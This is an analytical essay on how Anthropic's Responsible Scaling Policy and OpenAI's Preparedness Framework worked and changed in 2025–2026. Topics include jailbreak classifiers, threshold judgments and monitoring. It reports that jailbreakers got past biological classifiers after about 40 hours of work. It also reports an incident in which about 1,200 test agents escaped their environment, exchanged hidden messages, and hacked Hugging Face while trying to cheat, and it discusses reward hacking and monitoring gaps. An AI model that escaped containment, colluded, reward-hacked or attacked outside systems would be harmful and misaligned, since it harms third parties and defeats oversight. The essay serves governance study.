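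A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to give help it would normally refuse. The deployment standard in the ASL-3 safeguards is meant to stop people from using jailbreaks to get help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's main defence is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous ones. According to Karnofsky, researchers prioritized this work largely because the RSP put pressure on the company to resist jailbreaks.

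After the classifiers were invented, engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers, keep their running costs low, and keep both the classifiers and those systems up to date. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and decided who should get an exemption. Anthropic also had to make sure that other companies offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same protections.

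These people had different managers, different priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without the RSP, only some teams would have worked on jailbreaks, and the defenses would have been weak because an attacker needs only one gap. Because of the policy, everyone knew that the company's leaders had publicly adopted the goal of defending against jailbreaks. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions that might affect that goal and met regularly with the departments involved. The role was somewhat like that of Eastern University's safety coordinators, but with more authority.

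Anthropic's report on its safeguards also helped. Staff wrote it to explain to the board and the public why the company believed it met the ASL-3 standard. They had to collect information from all over the company, and in doing so they learned where the defences were weakest. Later, when someone proposed changing a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This gave cautious employees an easy argument to make, even though the report didn't forbid anything.

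It is less clear how much protection all this achieved. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, guessed that anyone could jailbreak any model on a specific question with about ten hours of effort. He admitted he had spent only about five hours looking into it. Others replied that his example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's classifiers did not yet aim to cover. A member of the team behind the example said they had later got past the biological defences too, after roughly 40 hours of work, and had reported the flaw so that it could be fixed. An attacker who has to make many attempts also gives the company more chances to notice.

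Forty hours would deter a curious user, but not a group serious about building a weapon. The policy clearly changed what Anthropic's staff did, but the evidence that this change would stop the most dangerous people is weaker. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether strong resistance to a few kinds of misuse was worth so much of the company's attention.

### Two readings of the security standard

ASL-3 also has a security standard, which is mainly meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights. Anthropic put a lot of effort into limiting how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under these limits, and the company might catch the theft in progress.

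Karnofsky thinks these limits were a reasonable bet, and that the RSP led Anthropic to build up its security capacity faster. But the policy emphasised model weights, so the company focused on them, and he worries that it neglected what he calls the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against all kinds of attack.

Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant that even a technically skilled employee with permission to use the weights should be unable to steal them. Others thought it didn't cover such people. Karnofsky considers the stricter goal unrealistic in the time Anthropic had, and thinks the company probably met the looser one even without the limits on data leaving its systems.

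On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the set of attackers that the policy's ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders. Later that month, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time.

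Anthropic called this a minor revision and explained why in the policy's changelog. The biological danger behind ASL-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unprotected model. Anthropic thought a jailbreak that works on every question was more likely than theft to lead to this, and that few employees could steal the weights. The relevant danger in AI research was that a model might sabotage the company from within, which could happen without anyone stealing the weights.

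These are decent arguments, although an employee who published the weights would give everyone an unprotected model at once. The timing is harder to defend. Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to declare that it complied, and settled the internal disagreement in favour of the reading that was easier to satisfy. Staff who had always held the looser reading could honestly regard this as a clarification, while those who held the stricter one would have seen the company lower its target. To decide between these views, we would need to know what the earlier version was meant to cover and how far the security team still was from the stricter standard that April.

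### Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold

When Anthropic wrote the RSP, it expected capability thresholds to be fairly easy to recognise. In biology, it instead found what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But a model can answer questions about viruses without being able to guide a novice through making one, so the tests didn't show that the risk was high either.

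Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months after activating ASL-3, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Given this uncertainty, Anthropic took the cautious option and applied the safeguards. It could do so because it had spent months preparing them and had found the burden reasonable. As in the invented case of the model that scored 48%, having safeguards ready makes it much easier to interpret a test result cautiously.

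Anthropic resolved its doubts about AI research the other way. Its AI R&D-4 threshold was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", as GovAI quotes it. By late 2025, models scored so well on the automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule this out, so it asked its staff whether the models had reached the threshold.

The survey for Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, *System Card*, November 2025) had a lenient pass mark. The result counted as evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold if most respondents thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. Almost half of the respondents could have believed that the model had crossed the threshold without changing the result. That is an odd standard for a safety test, because if even a quarter of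 the people who work with a model every day think it could replace a junior colleague, the company should find out why.

By February 2026 the survey had become the main evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The survey asked 16 employees whether the model could serve as a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. One of the 16 never directly answered this question.

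Sixteen people are too few to settle such a question. Even if all sixteen had said no and were a random sample, up to one in six of their colleagues might have said yes (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). A bigger survey would narrow that range but wouldn't remove the errors that the staff have in common. They use the model for similar work, many presumably own shares in the company, and they know their colleagues are preparing a launch.

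The survey still had some value, because few other people know both the job and the model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3 but that its system for deciding had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

Anthropic's report on the model's potential for sabotage makes the decision look better, because it addressed some of the same questions as the argument the company would have had to make if the model had crossed the threshold. The company therefore gave up less by ruling out this threshold than it would have by ruling out a higher one.

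### Pressure at the higher thresholds

The RSP had two higher thresholds, the ability to give substantial help to a moderately well-funded state weapons programme and the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. It did not say in detail what safeguards these would require. Staff generally understood that Anthropic would have to protect its weights from hackers working for governments, and the company's leaders thought models might well reach these thresholds within two years.

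Karnofsky saw no realistic way to be ready in time. Anthropic could have paused development, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so tightly that the effect would have been similar. He thought either would be a mistake while rivals carried on. Planning suffered as a result. Staff could try long shots, or make ordinary improvements and hope the thresholds were further away than they seemed.

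Karnofsky also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough. If Anthropic had declared a model over the threshold, its policy would have required it to stop or slow down, and he expected little public benefit from that. He wrote that he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable decisions.

One commenter replied that a company under pressure to misjudge risk shouldn't be trusted to govern itself, and that the pressure would grow as the technology became more valuable. Karnofsky answered that he had meant psychological pressure, like people's reluctance to admit a mistake, rather than anything executives had imposed. This is only partly reassuring. NASA's engineers accepted damaged O-rings without being ordered to, because they already knew the consequences of a delay.

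Karnofsky's account is good evidence that at least one senior person felt this pressure. It is much weaker evidence on whether the pressure changed any decisions, since people whose judgement has shifted usually still think it is reasonable. A better check would be to give outside experts the same test results, without telling them what the policy would require, and compare their conclusions with the company's.

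### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) presented the RSP as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so the company would have had to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment and with it the required pause, which had been the cause of the pressure.

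Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The policy therefore lists Anthropic's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to prevent its models from helping with known biological weapons, but security that could resist government hackers is now only an industry-wide recommendation.

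GovAI points out that the new policy reverses the starting position. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

In return, Anthropic added two kinds of document. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models and explaining why the benefits justify it. It has promised to acknowledge significant risks even when rivals' models are just as dangerous. It must also report notable departures from the safeguards it described last time. Karnofsky noticed this habit after the ASL-3 report, and the requirement extends it to the whole company.

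The other document is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but is not bound to meet. Karnofsky argues that people work harder towards goals they can reach, as a runner gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. On 2 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of the goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. These were early steps, and a goal that conflicts with a product launch would be a much better test of the roadmap.

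Some staff wondered whether the Roadmap would be as powerful as the old commitments. Karnofsky is fairly optimistic, because he thinks the old policy worked mostly through embarrassment and leaders' displeasure, and less through the threat to stop training. He may be right, but the work on jailbreaks succeeded when the RSP made safeguards, in Anthropic's words, "requirements for launching (and training) new models", so it can't show that a public goal alone would have been enough.

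### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next five months and published a redline each time.

| Version (2026) | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold; confirmation that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | Mostly clarification |
| 3.2 (29 April) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of Risk Reports, must approve the reviewers and gets regular briefings | Stronger |
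| 3.3 (26 May) | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; changes to when Anthropic must publish extra analysis of a single model | Threshold probably harder to cross |
| 3.4 (8 July) | New definition of the AI research threshold; Risk Reports may leave out the last 30 days; fewer staff receive the full version; Anthropic must disclose redactions | Mixed |

The AI research threshold has been the hardest to define. Anthropic created it in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, merged the two in version 3.0, and redefined it in versions 3.1 and 3.4. One way a model can now cross the threshold is if the rate of AI progress doubles, probably because AI is doing the research.

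Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, companies use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would produce a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so the pace of progress has doubled if companies achieve an 81-fold gain in a single year. Doubling the pace of improvement in algorithms alone isn't enough, because that would give 3 × 9 = 27.

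Version 3.4 dealt with a subtler case. Imagine that progress would have slowed to a threefold gain per year, but AI researchers kept it at nine. AI would have doubled the rate of progress compared with what would have happened without it, yet the world would see no acceleration. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't count. The threshold is meant to detect runaway progress, it reasoned, and a steady trend might simply continue. This is a sensible reading of the purpose, but it also means that AI could take over much of the company's research without crossing the line. (A model can also cross it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.)

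The biology threshold changed in a similar way in version 3.3. It now covers models that can substitute for the scarce, world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a critical commentary on a later model's release, argues that the earlier wording covered any significant help, so the new threshold is strictly harder to cross. It also objects that Anthropic called the change a clarification in the model's system card, although the policy correctly called it a revision. Someone who read only the system card could easily have missed that the rule had changed.

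As it had in 2024, Anthropic relaxed a deadline and said it wanted to avoid rushed work. Since version 3.4, a Risk Report need only describe the company's models and activities up to a chosen date, which can be as much as 30 days before publication. The next report, published on 14 August, used the full 30 days and covered events up to 15 July. The extra time may well have made the report more thorough, but readers may also know less about the newest models. Anthropic must still publish a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model.

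Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who can compare a report's unredacted and public versions. Anthropic had shared the unredacted version with all staff who had ordinary security clearance, and now has to share it with at least 200 employees. There is a case for this change because the company is growing and some of the material is very sensitive. But Anthropic relies partly on these employees to object if the public version leaves out something important.

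### Was the pause commitment binding?

The RSP always allowed Anthropic to revise it, but version 1.0 committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In an online discussion at the time, one critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read the policy, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

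Hubinger has since said he was explaining where the lines were, and never claimed they would stay there. Habryka finds this unconvincing and compares it to a website that assures a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company's hands. Some also told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the model weights from government hackers.

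Most of those conversations were private, so outsiders have to rely on his memory. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, provided stronger evidence when he admitted that the policy's early text and many employees' statements had presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3.0 reflects. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism, although he thought Hubinger's comment was a bad example of it. Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic is responsible for the impression, but he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what, or of who made important decisions because of it.

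The best argument on Anthropic's side is that the idea of a responsible scaling policy never required a company to stop while its rivals kept going. METR's original 2023 proposal suggested an exception for that situation, and Anthropic's RSP had one too. But METR's exception required the company to first exhaust its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language assumed the danger would be much clearer than it has turned out to be.

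The policy's history is also awkward for both sides. Zhu found that Anthropic had replaced version 1.0's broad promise with softer wording in October 2024, so critics who quoted the original in 2026 were quoting a superseded text. But versions 2.0 to 2.2 still said that the company would pause training if a model reached the relevant capabilities before ASL-3 security was in place, and they kept the general commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to Thomas, staff were discussing something like version 3.0 by January 2025. Anthropic published two revisions that spring and kept these commitments in both. The change was only a proposal then, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the new version only shortly before its release. Even so, someone deciding in 2025 whether to work for Anthropic would have wanted to know that the person advising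 the company on the RSP was trying to remove the policy's best-known commitment.

Outsiders had good reason to think the commitment was firm, and some Anthropic employees encouraged that belief. So "broken promise" is a fair description, even if Anthropic never gave up its formal right to change the policy.

### Three views of the rewrite

Karnofsky describes version 3.0 mainly as a correction of design flaws. He and others had chosen the old safeguards by asking what would make the risk low, without considering what a company could achieve, which led to impossible goals and distorted assessments. He says neither a sudden rise in danger nor a recent loss of hope in regulation prompted the change.

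Other people at Anthropic emphasised competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that the company was making a U-turn. Karnofsky acknowledges that colleagues give different accounts of what changed, depending on what they had thought the RSP was for. Both explanations can be true, but finding that a rule was badly designed is different from being unable to keep a good rule because of competitors.

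GovAI's researchers at first reacted negatively, then became more positive as they studied the details. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They preferred the last option, partly because relying on the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports, and that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework". They also thought a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

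The critics agree with more of this than their language suggests. Habryka called the old policy unworkable, and Mowshowitz thought it better for Anthropic to abandon its commitments openly than to break them quietly at a launch. They mainly object that Anthropic made promises it was always likely to break, benefited from people's trust in them, and now wants people to trust a new set. Chris Painter of METR had a different concern. He told *TIME* that without a clear line that triggers a halt, danger could rise gradually with no single moment setting off an alarm.

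Some of this disagreement is about ethics and can't be settled by evidence, but the rest is easier to test. If Karnofsky is right that the threat of a pause distorted Anthropic's judgement, the company should now be quicker to say that a model has crossed a threshold, because it has removed the main penalty for crossing one. Researchers could compare its borderline decisions before and after February 2026. The revised definitions are so far slight evidence against his view, since Anthropic made two thresholds harder to cross in some respects after removing the penalty, though it may have done so because it understood the dangers better. Crossing the AI research threshold also still has consequences, including a compulsory outside review if the company has heavily redacted its report.

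Internal documents would help more. Dated drafts of version 3.0 would show whether its writers started from problems that staff had encountered or from rivals' progress. Recruitment messages and investor presentations from 2023 and 2024 would show how firmly Anthropic described the commitment to people who relied on it, and would provide the specifics Karnofsky requested.

Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. The absence of a pause would prove less, because the company might never need one. If a Roadmap goal on security falls behind schedule just before a major launch, it would be more informative to see whether Anthropic delays the launch, misses the goal and says so, or rewrites the goal.

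## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in 2026: a disputed clause, an incident and a rewrite

Between February and July 2026, while Anthropic published five versions of its policy, OpenAI kept the April 2025 text of its Preparedness Framework, but what the framework meant in practice changed. In February OpenAI announced a narrow reading of one of the framework's safeguards. In July its models broke into another company's systems during a test that OpenAI's monitors did not cover. By the end of August OpenAI had paused some training, extended its monitoring and decided to rewrite the framework.

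### The words "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company wasn't certain that the model had reached this level, but treated it as High as a precaution. The model had passed the thresholds for all three of the company's hacking tests, so OpenAI could not rule it out.

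The framework has a table that lists each level's risks beside the safeguards. For High cybersecurity, one entry requires safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These protect against a model that acts contrary to its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or evading monitoring.

The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were required only when a model had High cybersecurity ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had already given this explanation in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in later versions.

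The phrase OpenAI used for the condition was already in the table, but in the column of risks rather than the column of safeguards. The risks column describes two dangers: attackers could launch many more attacks, and a model with both hacking ability and long-range autonomy might get past OpenAI's own controls. The misalignment safeguards clearly respond to the second danger, and their column has the heading "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". Someone who wrote the table with both dangers in mind could easily have assumed that the condition carried over to the safeguards.

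However, the entry for the safeguard contains no such condition, and other parts of the framework fit badly with one. An appendix lists several ways OpenAI can show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. One is to show, through tests of long-range autonomy, that the model can't act on its own. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to meet the requirement, and OpenAI has to demonstrate it. OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no robust tests for this in February and relied on substitutes. It told Nolan that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion.

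A second table in the framework covers long-range autonomy. It calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category, presumably only when the model also has long-range autonomy. If so, OpenAI's reading makes the cybersecurity entry almost redundant, because the second table would already cover the same models. Well before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new framework, had described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers misalignment safeguards.

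The two abilities are also hard to separate. A model can count as High in cybersecurity if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, enough steps to cause a High-level harm ("e.g., a cyberattack"), including tricking people where necessary. OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate whole attacks, so it is hard to see how the company could be confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

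The test results were mixed. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI credited the model with "improved long-horizon autonomy" based on its own exercises, and US government testers found that it was still making progress after tens of hours.

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. OpenAI may be right about what its staff meant when they wrote the table, but only drafts from before April 2025 could confirm that.

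OpenAI also treated two uncertain abilities of the same model in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had the hacking ability because it couldn't rule it out, but that the model lacked autonomy because it had no evidence of it. One reason may be that, as at Anthropic, caution was easier where the required safeguards already existed. Staff had spent months building safeguards against misuse by customers, and those were ready, but the safeguards against misalignment were not. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but the monitors reviewed activity only afterwards, and the company conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

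Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, agreed, and notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release. The office of California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. The dispute came before 28 May, when OpenAI (2026) published its separate document for complying with the law.

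OpenAI did at least announce its reading publicly, even though the framework's text stayed the same.

### A test that the monitors did not cover

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had recently released, and of a more capable research model that it did not plan to release. Agents, copies of a model that each work on a task alone, got out of the test environment. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

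OpenAI's customer products already had safeguards that would probably have helped: standing instructions to the model, filters for dangerous requests, and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI left these out of the test to measure the models' full abilities. When it later ran the same kind of test with the standard ChatGPT setup, it found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

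Turning off the filters was reasonable, since a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks. Going without monitoring is harder to justify, because a monitor that only alerts staff wouldn't change the score. OpenAI was using other AI models to monitor the written reasoning of its models in many large training runs and most internal coding work. It had not extended this monitoring to the evaluations in the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company had considered the monitored work the riskiest because it gave advanced models access to tools and sensitive systems.

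OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but during the investigation staff had improved the monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. The result therefore doesn't show how well the monitors would have done without knowledge of the incident.

The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, connected the incident to the February dispute. The model that attacked Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy, he argued, "so where are the safeguards now?" GPT-5.3-Codex was an earlier model, so the incident doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about it. The disputed safeguard also might not have covered the July tests. They involved tens of thousands of agents, which is surely large-scale, but OpenAI could argue that an evaluation isn't a "deployment". Still, if the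 company had accepted the stricter reading in February, it would have had to build monitoring good enough for a Safeguards Report, and by July it might have been ready to extend that monitoring to evaluations.

### Earlier warnings and who could stop the tests

Staff noticed signs of trouble at least three times before the attack. The dates and decisions below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

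| Date (2026) | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the hacking evaluation and its message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
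| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to a shared internal service | They opened a security incident, took the service offline and rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The security tool raised another alert | Responders began stopping the evaluations, and the next day they connected the activity to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

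Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but eight days later the leaders of the outage response did not understand that agents were communicating, or why it mattered. They dealt with what looked like a conventional security problem by closing the route into the service, removing exposed passwords and telling the software's supplier about the flaw. These repairs were sensible, but the models still had the same tendencies when the tests restarted.

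OpenAI now says such behaviour doesn't always fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. Tracing the June alert to a hacking test may also have made it seem less alarming, since the models were supposed to be hacking. OpenAI hasn't published the on-call staff's reasons, so this is a guess.

It is unclear who had the authority to stop the tests in June. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who can pause or end a run, isolate a system and approve a restart, which suggests that the rules were not clear enough before. For the most serious alerts, the company now also expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

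The new rule may be the most important organisational change of the year. Staff let the June evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would need a positive reason to let it continue. At least for severe alerts, OpenAI has moved the burden of proof in the direction Barkett and colleagues recommended.

Almost all the evidence about these decisions comes from OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for the research organisation METR, and Greenblatt for another, Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and read or analysed more than a thousand records of the agents' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine, starting on 26 June, and their work mostly covered the week from 7 July. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes, so they could establish a lot about the models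 but little about the staff.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators said that none of the removed material was important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings. Nobody independent has published an account of why the 27 June alert didn't stop the tests. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, also found that OpenAI's report left broader questions about governance unanswered.

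### From the incident to the Critical threshold

Four days after OpenAI disclosed its role, several safety experts argued that its models had probably reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

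Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the models had crossed the threshold, but he accepted that the first route might require more serious flaws than those the models had exploited. The second route is harder for OpenAI to dismiss. OpenAI concluded in its own technical report that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", and no human had directed this attack. OpenAI could reply that hundreds of agents carried out the attack together, whereas the threshold describes what a single model can do. This defence would be weak if anyone with access to the model could run hundreds of copies.

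OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the threshold. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. A Critical designation might have added little in practice, but it would have set a precedent for how to interpret the threshold. OpenAI first applied the label to a different model.

That model was Astra, which OpenAI said was not involved in the attack. On 7 August the company decided that it couldn't rule out Critical ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what it had done in response to both Astra and the incident:

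- It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models intended for release.
- It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold.
- It required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, it extended this to all use with tools.

Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power an activity uses, although this varies a lot. The figure applies only to monitored work, not to all of OpenAI's computers, so The Next Web overstated it by calling it "a fifth of the machine". It is still a substantial amount for a company that is short of computing power.

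OpenAI has described its motives in slightly different ways. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Eight days later it wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards in response to the incident and, separately, to Astra's abilities. Both could be true if staff were already developing some of the measures and the incident made them more urgent. But the differing accounts make it harder to tell how much OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face had never noticed the break-in.

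It is also unclear whether the pause counted as the halt the framework requires. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has "specified" adequate safeguards, but the framework gives detailed examples of safeguards only for the High level. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Instead, its staff had to work out what Critical safeguards should be while already applying them to Astra.

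By 18 August, some of Astra's training and tests met the new requirements, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. This is consistent with the framework if the new controls meet the Critical standard, but OpenAI itself decides whether they do. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released the model two days later. OpenAI evidently believed by then that it had already met the requirements for a Critical model. Outsiders can check the dates, but they can't tell whether OpenAI made the designation when it did because the safeguards were ready or because the launch was due.

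### Repair, strengthening and what lasted

OpenAI both repaired and strengthened its safeguards. Extending the monitors to evaluations was a repair, because it closed a gap that had already let something go wrong. The 30-minute rule was also a response to failure, but it made OpenAI's practice stricter in situations unrelated to this test. Monitoring all use of Astra with tools went further, since it covered work that had not caused the incident.

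The text of the framework was the last thing to change. In February OpenAI promised to clarify the disputed clause in a future version, but six months later the clause was unchanged. The incident and Astra's test results led OpenAI to decide on 18 August to rewrite the framework. OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing document. This history fits neither decoupling nor simple drift very well. A company that kept its framework only for show would not have delayed its largest training run, and practice became stricter while the text stayed the same.

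eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* asked whether the emergency measures would become permanent requirements. There is some evidence that they outlasted Astra's release. The 2025 framework covered training only in some cases, but OpenAI's November account of its practice, *Managing frontier AI risk*, still treated research as a stage of its own more than two months after the launch.

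This doesn't show how consistently staff apply the new rules. In October, METR reported that its tests had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in late July. It would be more useful to know how many tool-using evaluations have run without a monitor since September, and how often responders have paused a run because they couldn't decide within 30 minutes.

The new rules could weaken through routine judgements about risk. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, told reporters that requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see". This is sensible, but someone has to assign a level of risk to each piece of work, and a team that wants to avoid the 20% overhead has a reason to describe its experiment as low-risk. OpenAI made a similar judgement before July when it decided which work was "highest-risk", and it left out the evaluations that went wrong.

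It is also unclear who will maintain the framework. If the disputed report about the preparedness team is right, OpenAI has divided the team's work among existing teams (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). This could bring safety staff closer to the engineers who run the tests, but it could also make it harder to notice when several teams have each seen part of the same problem.

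### Normalized deviance or a missing control?

The published record only weakly supports applying Vaughan's concept to the warnings before the July attack, because the concept requires a group to come to accept a warning sign as normal. As with the O-rings, staff saw something that broke their own rules, nothing terrible happened, and the work continued. But the May, June and July observations apparently involved different people, and there is no sign that staff treated an earlier decision as a precedent for the later cases. The response also became stricter. Staff let the evaluation continue in June, but in July they opened an incident and took a service offline.

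Structural secrecy explains more of it. People in different parts of the company knew about the message board, the forbidden internet access and the compromised service, but the leaders who decided how to respond in July did not know all of this. OpenAI's controls also had a plain gap, because nobody had applied the monitors to these tests.

Cheating by the models is a better candidate for normalization. OpenAI describes "reward hacking", in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, as a common problem in all current frontier models. The company usually responded by finding and patching each trick, much as NASA came to treat foam loss as a maintenance matter. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed its records and found that some forms of cheating had become more common during training runs that contributed to the research model. In some cases, the training had rewarded the model for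 probing systems it was not supposed to touch.

But OpenAI found this increase only in retrospect. NASA's engineers had seen each damaged ring and formally accepted it, whereas OpenAI's staff can't have accepted a trend they hadn't measured. They may have become used to cheating in general without knowing that it was getting more serious. If the company's records showed that staff had closed many similar alerts because they came from hacking tests, that would be good evidence of normalization. If the alert on 27 June was the first of its kind, inexperience would be a better explanation.

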